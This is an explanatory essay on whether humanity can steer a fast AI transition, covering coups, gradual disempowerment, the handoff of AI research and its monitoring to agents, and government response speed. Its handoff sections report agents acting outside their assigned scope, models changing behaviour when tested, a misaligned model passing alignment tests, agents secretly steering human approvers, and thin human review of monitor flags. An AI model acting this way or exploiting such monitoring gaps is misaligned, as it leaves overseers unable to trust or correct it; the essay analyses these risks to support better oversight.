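AI could also make a coup harder if developers built systems that refused illegal orders and let outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. These measures would protect people less well against the leaders of the companies that train the systems. A group that seized power would have to trust its AI, with few people left to check it, so a human takeover might make a later AI takeover more likely.

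Concentrated power helps with steering in one way, since a single developer far ahead of its rivals can slow down without being overtaken, while ten equal competitors may be unable to agree on anything. But concentration also makes bad choices harder for anyone else to correct, and it makes errors more uniform. Human decision-makers tend to make different mistakes at different times, whereas a few similar models could make the same mistake everywhere at once. Chin and colleagues report an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses' direct access to language models.

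### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose their influence slowly, without a coup or a sudden jump in AI capabilities, as institutions stop depending on human work and consent. This is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues use six claims to argue that it could happen.

They begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but aren't guaranteed to. They acknowledge large exceptions, such as the markets that sustain human trafficking. People whom these institutions have always treated badly may see less to lose, but the argument requires only that the institutions respond to people's wants to some degree and could stop doing so.

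The second claim is that institutions respond to people partly because people vote, strike and boycott companies, and partly because institutions need them. The economy supplies coffee to people who want it because those people earn money by doing useful work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have a reason to educate their subjects. In South Korea and Taiwan, that education helped bring about democracy two generations later. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent.

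They claim that both kinds of influence would therefore weaken as AI took over human work. Their main evidence comes from "rentier states", which fund themselves mainly from sources such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many countries treat retired people well although they no longer work. These cases suggest that strong institutions can protect people whose labour the state could do without. Still, Norway needs workers to run everything else, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old. Nobody has seen what happens when a state needs almost none of its citizens, so the evidence is much better support for the claim that people would lose influence than for any estimate of how much they would lose.

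Fourth, institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that kept close human oversight of its decisions might lose out to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of rivalry between states which found that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". AI systems might behave better than the employees they replaced, for instance by refusing to help sell a harmful product. But that would help only if companies couldn't switch to a system that complied.

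*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in real life, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. The early stages may therefore not look like AI replacing humans. If these teams outcompeted people working alone but produced work that didn't reflect human values, important work could drift away from those values while humans still appeared to be doing it.

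The fifth claim is that trouble in one institution would spread to others. Institutions can check each other, as when states regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also transmit harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people who had lost their jobs could still buy what they needed, but they would depend for that income on a state that no longer depended on them.

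Finally, if enough institutions drifted in the same direction, people would lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the milder version, they would stay comfortable but direct an ever smaller share of what happened in the world. In the severe version, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. The evidence is thinnest here. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of human influence and the loss of any means of restoring it, and argue that each needs its own evidence. Most of the evidence from Kulveit and colleagues concerns the first two.

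Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the argument as a whole. In his view, it describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and in which every feedback makes matters worse. Historically, people have shaped and resisted new technologies as well as adapted to them. They also react to what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes the panic that ruins it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI arrives.

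This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but a weaker reason to think it couldn't happen. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to adopt AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. Strikes and mass refusals also work mainly because employers and governments need people, so they would be most effective before AI had replaced much human work.

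A slower transition would therefore give people longer to organise while they still had bargaining power, but it wouldn't remove the incentives. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that limits on AI's influence would probably be stopgaps. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might lose ground to countries that didn't.

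### A veto without understanding

In the last case, people can still legally reject anything AI proposes, but they can't understand the proposals. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections continue but gradually matter less.

People can fail to use a veto even when they could easily understand what they were approving. Chin and colleagues describe how Starbucks in South Korea began promoting a tumbler it called a "tank" on 18 May 2026, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and none pointed out the date's significance. Someone then added a slogan, which AI had reportedly suggested, without submitting it for approval. The company later fired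 its chief executive.

Paying attention to a proposal isn't enough if people can't understand it. Chin and colleagues draw on a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which holds that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates. Someone who can't predict the effects of approving or rejecting a proposal is guessing. A veto also allows only two responses, which is very few when many things could go wrong. And if hospitals or power grids already rely on the system, saying no may be dangerous.

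People often approve things they only partly understand. Patients consent to operations, and judges rely on expert witnesses. These arrangements work tolerably well because people can get a second opinion, look at a track record and often reverse a decision that turns out badly. A person with a veto over AI could steer in the same way. That would stop working if every adviser were a version of the same AI, or if the harm appeared only after it was too late to undo. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may need more AI to review AI decisions, in which case the value of a veto would depend largely on whether the reviewing systems were independent.

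EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes a disagreement between people who think humans will see problems and fix them as they arise and people who think the important problems will stay hidden until humans have lost control. Even poorly informed people can steer by trial and error if problems are visible, but otherwise nobody will know when to use the veto.

### Whether humanity steers now

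A sceptic might reply that humanity has never steered. It has no central authority and no agreed goals, and markets and military rivalry have shaped much of its history. During the nuclear arms race, each side had reasons to build more weapons, and the buildup put both in more danger. Some writers conclude that people can't lose control of AI, because they never had control.

Control is a matter of degree. Chin and colleagues explain that absolute control is impossible for anyone, because plans fail, information is incomplete and nobody can prepare for every disturbance. It matters more whether a failure dies down or grows until recovery is impossible. Voters can remove a bad government, and countries have rebuilt after terrible wars. Much of the steering humanity does now is slow correction after the damage has begun.

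The fair comparison is therefore with this imperfect steering, which is still much better than none. Every possible future, including one without AI, falls short of perfect control, so that standard can't help anyone choose between a fast transition and a slow one.

AI might help people steer better than they do now by helping large groups deliberate, forecasting the effects of policies, or representing people in negotiations too fast for them to follow. Even a slow transition might leave people with less influence than they have today, since gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The case against rushing therefore requires showing both that a fast transition would threaten the steering people have now and that a slower one would preserve more of it.

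Human control over AI is difficult to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), which widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure. The gap may also widen and still leave a safe margin, or stay constant at a size that is already dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues propose narrower measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it.

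Another useful measure is how long people take to respond to a warning. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about the ozone layer and the treaty to protect it, a delay that was tolerable because the damage was gradual. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, people would have to respond in about sixteen months to keep up equally well.

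## Handing AI research and its oversight to AI agents

An intelligence explosion would start inside a few AI companies, so their staff would be the first to find out whether people can still steer AI development at that speed. Unlike any regulator, they can read the records of what their AI systems do, change the systems' instructions and switch them off. But the companies are passing more and more of their research and its oversight to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this transfer "handoff". The report, published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, divides handoff into three stages: agents do the research, then review it, and finally decide what to do next. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors without any human direction,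 review or approval.

### Agents do the work

The leading companies have nearly finished handing AI research over to AI agents. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code going into Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026, according to the company's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers AI research and development work beyond coding. It uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At the next level, "AI leads", agents do most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at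 "AI collaborates" or above, including the 26% at "AI leads". None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. At OpenAI, agents ran for less total time than humans worked before June. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, and the company later reported a figure of 5.7 for November. Running time is a poor measure of progress because an agent can spend hours on an idea that a good researcher would have dropped. OpenAI also warns that such numbers are hard to interpret.

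### Agents review the work

Nobody could read everything that 30,000 agents produce, so the companies use other AI systems to monitor them, flag suspicious activity, and pass a small part of it to people. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that dedicated safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what the agents do.

The calculation for OpenAI uses the company's March 2026 account of how it monitors its coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the system had covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 of them, or roughly 0.001% to 0.01%, raised alerts that went to staff. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

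At Anthropic, people read an even smaller share of agent activity. According to the company's August risk report, monitors flag about 100,000 records of this activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The September measurements show that monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

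These percentages leave out the engineers who look at an agent's work as they use it. Oversight can also be good when people review only a low share of the work, just as a bank can catch fraud without staff reading every card payment. Reading 50 records a week would be enough if the monitors reliably picked the right 50. But Anthropic says it did not extensively test the later steps, in which AI summarises the flagged records and people review them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

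Reviewers also have to act in time. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden surge of flags would be harder to handle. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to get through them, though a company could presumably assign more staff.

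People may also understand less of what they do read. Anthropic acknowledged in February that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Its research on its own engineers found that some worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output as they did less of the work themselves. One employee said in *When AI builds itself* that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

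### Agents decide what to do next

Decisions are the least automated part of the process. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish setting direction (choosing research questions and experiments) from authorisation (approving steps where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model). People at both companies still do most of the direction-setting and all of the authorisation. At OpenAI, very little of what coding agents write is high-level planning.

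AI agents have begun to direct research in limited settings. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

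Anthropic also tested the agents' judgement at 129 points where a researcher had chosen a poor next step. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. According to Globaia's summary, METR's autumn assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

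Pistillo and colleagues claim more about this stage than their sources do. They treat the 26% figure as a sign that important decisions, including those about safety and release, are passing to agents, but the "AI leads" level is defined as one where people supervise and approve the work. They also write that companies expect handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028. But OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", and Jack Clark of Anthropic has given odds, not a schedule, for a model training its own successor.

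Their warning about averages is more convincing. A company could report that people are involved in most of its research even though agents already handle every task in one line of research, which might be the most important one.

### Why the last human steps come under the most pressure

Suppose that developing a new model takes 100 days: 90 days of work that AI could do and 10 days of human review and decisions. At first, a company that dropped the human steps would save only a tenth of the time, a small reward for a large risk. Once AI does its 90 days of work almost instantly, the human steps take up nearly all of the remaining 10 days. Halving them would now roughly double the company's speed, and removing them would leave only the time the computers need. Although people are as fast and useful as before, the company now forgoes ten times as much progress for each day they take.

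Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already experienced it. As agents wrote more code, human code review became a bottleneck. The company's October research on its own workforce found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This probably exaggerates how much people slow research down, because one person can leave several sessions waiting while working on another. Still, the wait for human input is an obvious target for anyone who wants to speed up the process.

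Competition gives companies more to lose from the delay. Anthropic wrote in May that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this has reason to worry about losing even a few weeks. The steps that humans keep doing longest are likely to be the ones that companies least trust AI to do, such as judging whether a model is safe. Companies are therefore under the most pressure to automate the steps where a mistake would do the most harm.

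### How a flaw could pass to the next generation

To build a new model, companies use training data, a signal that rewards good answers, and tests of what the model has learned. AI agents already help with all three. If an agent has a flaw that its developers missed, such as a tendency to put high scores ahead of honest results, it might select training data that encourages the same flaw or reward answers that show it. If agents also design the tests and summarise the results, staff may not notice that the new model shares the flaw. They would then use that model, which would have more skill than its predecessor and perhaps more access, to help build the next one.

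Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". They mainly worry about agents that deliberately sabotage training or tests, but a flaw could also spread by accident. Even a small risk in each generation adds up if nothing removes the flaws. If each new model had a 5% chance of picking up a serious flaw that tests missed, and every successor kept it, the tenth model would have about a 40% chance of having one. A fast transition would produce those ten models sooner and leave less time to examine each.

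The best-supported claim is that tests can miss a flaw. In 2026 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's production models. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and changing their behaviour. Agents at all the leading AI companies acted outside their assigned scope in 2026, and *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes how much one company had to search to find its cases. However, one model's misbehaviour does not show that its successor will inherit it, and Pistillo and colleagues present the full cycle as a possibility that nobody has yet observed.

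Anthropic suggests that well-aligned models could find better ways to align their successors, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But today's rare misalignment could also become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lost control. The company adds that it may be unable to build the tools it would need to detect which of these was happening. One partial safeguard would be to have each model tested by people and systems that had no part in building it.

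OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that humans could lose control as a result of this handoff. OpenAI warned in September that without enough caution, recursive self-improvement could lead to "humans losing practical control over AI development". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council that AI could outpace people's ability to understand events and step in. Anthropic wrote that such systems "could outrun our ability to understand and control" them. None of these warnings includes a probability. Talk of uncontrollable power can also impress investors, though OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely is harder to explain as advertising.

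### People still make the important decisions

Defenders of the companies can point out that in late 2026 people still set the main research goals and approved major releases. As long as that continues, people may keep control even if agents do almost all the work, much as a minister can run a department without drafting its documents.

Handing AI research and its oversight to AI agents works only if the people who approve a proposal form their own view of it. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic researchers, participants chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour in 86% of cases. The agents were steering people on purpose, so the result measures what a misaligned agent could achieve and may not apply to an ordinary one.

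Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies test their human approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many get rejected. If senior staff rejected nearly all of the flawed proposals, that would be good evidence that human approval is still a real check. If they accepted most, people would be in charge in name only. It would also help to know which decisions agents may never make. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but did not specify which.

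### AI could improve oversight

Automating AI research could narrow its "oversight gap", which Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Agents leave far more detailed records than people do, and a company can watch them constantly, which human employees would not tolerate. Researchers who no longer write code could spend that time checking results, and better models might make fewer mistakes.

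The same paper describes how automation could widen the gap. Agents produce more work to check, and some of their results may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors. Each decision also matters more when the next model is a bigger step up from the last. Researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable instead of on oversight.

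There is some evidence that AI reviewers are useful. Anthropic found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website. OpenAI's monitor, according to IT Brief UK, flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. But neither result measures how often a monitor misses problems that people also miss, and finding ordinary bugs is easier than finding flaws an agent is trying to hide. Monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch, especially if both are versions of the same model.

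A better test would plant known flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the people behind them. American airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published one that includes the human reviewers. Tracking the share of missed flaws as the agents became more capable would show whether AI was improving oversight or oversight was falling behind. The test might still make oversight look better than it is, because people and models are both more careful when they suspect a test.

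In one week of July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety work, 杨宸 (Yang Chen) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. If automation helped safety research as much as capabilities research, safety research should keep pace as the total grew. Outsiders cannot yet check these numbers, because METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to verify how much computing power went to safety, but that part was dropped midway.

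### Companies can choose to keep people involved

A company can also keep people in the process even when they slow it down, and OpenAI has shown that restraint is possible. After a security incident in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it further restricted its Astra model. Computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but OpenAI found that increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Limits on one system may therefore do little to slow the company as a whole.

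It would be more impressive if a company kept a human step after a rival had dropped it. Outsiders could check for this by looking at how long staff spend on each approval and how much computing power agents may use without permission. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose tracking how often AI is involved in high-stakes decisions. They would be particularly concerned if this rose along with the number of defects in the agents' work.

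Outsiders are starting to get the access they would need. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic can redact what METR publishes, as it did with most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of how fast its research was accelerating. Evaluators who report that a company has removed people from a decision also cannot make it put them back. Anthropic itself argues that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who was in the lead. A company that wants to keep people involved may therefore need assurance that its rivals will do the same, which it cannot provide by itself.

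## Whether governments could keep up or slow things down

A government can bind all AI companies at once, so it can assure each one that its rivals face the same limits. The companies cannot give each other that assurance. A government can also act on behalf of people who don't work at these companies. But to do either, it has to find out what is happening inside the companies, agree on a response and put it into effect before the situation changes again.

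### A century of change in a decade

To show how hard it could be for governments to keep up, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have followed about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have taken 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

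MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably compress the next century's worth of technological progress into a much shorter time. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI does a small share of research. Once AI does about as much as people do, the combined total would grow at close to AI's rate, and they expect technological progress to speed up with it.

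The last step is the least certain. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulatory approval all take time. In that case, governments would still have to cope with very rapid change in AI and in digital fields such as computer security, but they would have more time to respond to other technologies.

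### What does not speed up

If everything became ten times faster, including people, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. Problems arise when some things speed up and others don't. In a second version of their thought experiment, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the century after 1925 brings the same technologies at the usual speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development and decide what to do about it.

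Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. In 2020 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Better AI would not have made the meeting happen sooner. The agency could ask for a shorter notice period, but the notice also gives outsiders time to prepare objections, so shortening it would leave them less chance to correct a mistake.

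Uneven acceleration can also favour attack over defence. Suppose a vaccine takes six months to design and another twelve to make and deliver. If AI cut the design time to a week, the response would still take more than a year. An attacker who used AI to design a virus might save just as much time and would need no factories or clinics. Chan and colleagues add that the order of advances matters, since models that can help design a pathogen might arrive before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

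Governments can do some of the slow work beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures that don't require knowing which virus is coming: stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for detecting new pathogens, and a type of ultraviolet lighting for indoor spaces.

### Which decisions can wait for AI advice

A government might reasonably prefer to wait. If aligned superintelligence is coming, it could give ministers far better advice than they can get now, and much of today's preparation would be unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, AI could soon do most of what people achieve by searching for new drugs by hand, and do it much faster. Nanotechnology and tools for reshaping people's preferences will probably arrive late enough that most of the preparation for them can wait.

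Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. People trying to seize power with AI's help might need only moderately advanced systems, because they would already have some power. If they succeeded, they would control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to undo what they had done.

Other problems may arise late but be solvable only early. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may be those who held office when it began. Early rules can also last for decades. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later.

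Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side had won, it would have no reason to make such a deal, and it might have no reason to keep one it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could eventually help countries make promises they cannot break, but the United States and China would probably have to sign before they could rely on such technology.

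Governments can also choose to postpone a problem. If countries agreed not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, they could consult much better advisers before anyone claimed another star.

Waiting for AI advice helps only if officials can use it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the US and UK could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Procurement rules, privacy concerns or mistrust could leave a minister without AI help at a crucial moment. The AI's character also matters, since one AI might tell a politician how to win the next election while another would refuse to serve such narrow interests. Changing the rules and training staff now would be worthwhile even if AI progress stayed slow.

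### How long a law takes

Suppose a law takes effect 18 months after it passes. If AI is progressing at twice its former pace, it will make three years' worth of progress before the law takes effect. At ten times the former pace, it will make 15 years' worth. If the pace is still rising, the most change comes at the end of the delay. In the growth model with r at 1.5, starting when AI does all AI research, AI makes about three years' worth of progress in the first 18 months and almost as much again in the next three months.

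Eighteen months is the delay in the strongest AI bill before the US Congress in December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it with two others. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and all would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require of companies:

| Bill | What it would do |
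|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rely on independent organisations to check models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model, also relying on independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, against binding standards |

SAFE is the only one of the three that has a Republican backer and deals directly with recursive self-improvement. It would have models tested before internal use, which matters because an intelligence explosion would begin with models the public had never seen. But if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028. That is four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, and later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman one. Only the power to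 issue emergency orders to halt would start almost at once.

Passage by January is also very unlikely. On 19 November, the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

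Congress can sometimes move quickly. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* praised it for turning a 269-page draft into the original FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, between June and July. In September Senator Adam Schiff asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and less than three months later he introduced MONITOR. But passing a bill is harder than introducing one. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December the revised FRONTIER Act left stronger state laws in place, and the Republican who sponsored the original was not formally backing the new version.

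### What governments cannot see

A regulator with strong powers would still need to know when to use them. Chan and colleagues looked at existing reporting rules, including state laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. They found that the rules either do not adequately cover the AI systems companies use in their own research or do not specify what companies have to measure. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose what to include.

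Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they oversee the AI systems involved. They also want a breakdown of research spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Estimates of r can't improve much without those figures. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a similar proposal from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

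Better reporting would not be enough if nobody knew how to interpret the results. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the most important requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. A legislature that sets a deadline for using such a test cannot guarantee that scientists will have invented one by then.

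Regulators also need enough independence to report unwelcome findings. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at an independent AI centre within the Commerce Department had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. All three bills would also put their new regulator in the Commerce Department.

### What governments have done quickly

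The US government has already shown that it can take a leading model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Later OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

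The Commerce Department stopped a few models for 19 days using powers it already had, without needing to wait for Congress. This is good evidence that governments are not always too slow. But a company may still be able to use a model withdrawn from customers to build the next one. Stopping a few models briefly is also much easier than deciding how fast a whole industry should go for several years.

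When officials are free from procedure, they can act quickly, but their mistakes can be hard to correct. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers could slow every company except one it favoured. Published criteria would make such favouritism harder, but would take time to write.

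The White House has also used persuasion. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a safety accord. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that each company had agreed to hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

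Even these fairly quick steps would look slow beside much faster AI progress:

| Step | Time taken | Progress at twice the former pace | Progress at ten times the former pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the draft of the FRONTIER Act to its introduction | 7 weeks | 3 months' worth | 16 months' worth |
| From the White House accord to its first deadline | 3 months | 6 months' worth | 2.5 years' worth |
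| From passage of SAFE to the start of most measures | 18 months | 3 years' worth | 15 years' worth |

A determined government could probably keep up with twice the former pace by using its executive powers and writing laws it could update. At ten times the former pace, even a response that took three months would be badly out of date unless officials had prepared most of it beforehand.

### Setting conditions in advance

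For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence arrives. For example, a legislature could decide today that any company whose pace of progress doubled must pass a safety review before expanding its automated research. The long debate over what to do would then end before the fast period began.

The conditions could include better monitoring of automated research, wider consultation, or a limit on how fast capabilities may grow. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments, companies and data centre operators work out how to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else. Some risky tests could be run only on networks without internet access.

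It is hard to choose a trigger that people can measure. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not have been certain whether the company's progress had passed a threshold of exactly 2, which would have left plenty of room for legal disputes. A lower threshold would give more warning but cause more false alarms.

SAFE would allow the government to limit growth directly. The government could require companies to obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would, in effect, let the government ban fully automated AI research.

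Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to measure than capabilities, but limiting them may achieve less. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard was falling by a factor of three each year. If a regulator froze a company's computing power, better algorithms could therefore help the company as much as tripling that power every year. Automated researchers might find such improvements even faster. A limit would work better if it covered the computing power companies use for automated research, but inspectors would then have to know what the chips were doing.

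A ban on recursive self-improvement would need a definition of it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a company would break the ban if it used a coding agent to improve its training process, or let an agent run experiments and select the best results. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is generally cautious about new regulation, but the question matters to supporters of a ban too. Limiting the pace of improvement would partly avoid the problem of definition, because the limit would apply whatever methods a company used. Lorica sees more promise in making companies test internal models before using them to build successors, though he asks who would decide whether a model had passed.

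### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic urged preparation for a coordinated slowdown. Preparing would keep the option open without committing anyone to it, and the company's objection to pausing alone would not apply to a joint slowdown.

However, private coordination may be illegal. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI from the companies' leaders was an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)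 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit does not establish that supporting a slowdown is illegal. Still, customers have a real interest in preventing companies from agreeing, even for good reasons, to improve their products more slowly. A slowdown ordered by the government would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with rivals. The legal risk therefore makes companies more dependent on governments, which usually act more slowly.

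An agreement between countries would also need a way to detect cheating. Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools before any agreement exists. They cite the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) among the work on verification, and also on how countries might deter each other from expanding automated research. Less ambitious steps, such as sharing incident reports and rehearsing a crisis together, could reduce the risk that one country attacks another because it fears falling behind.

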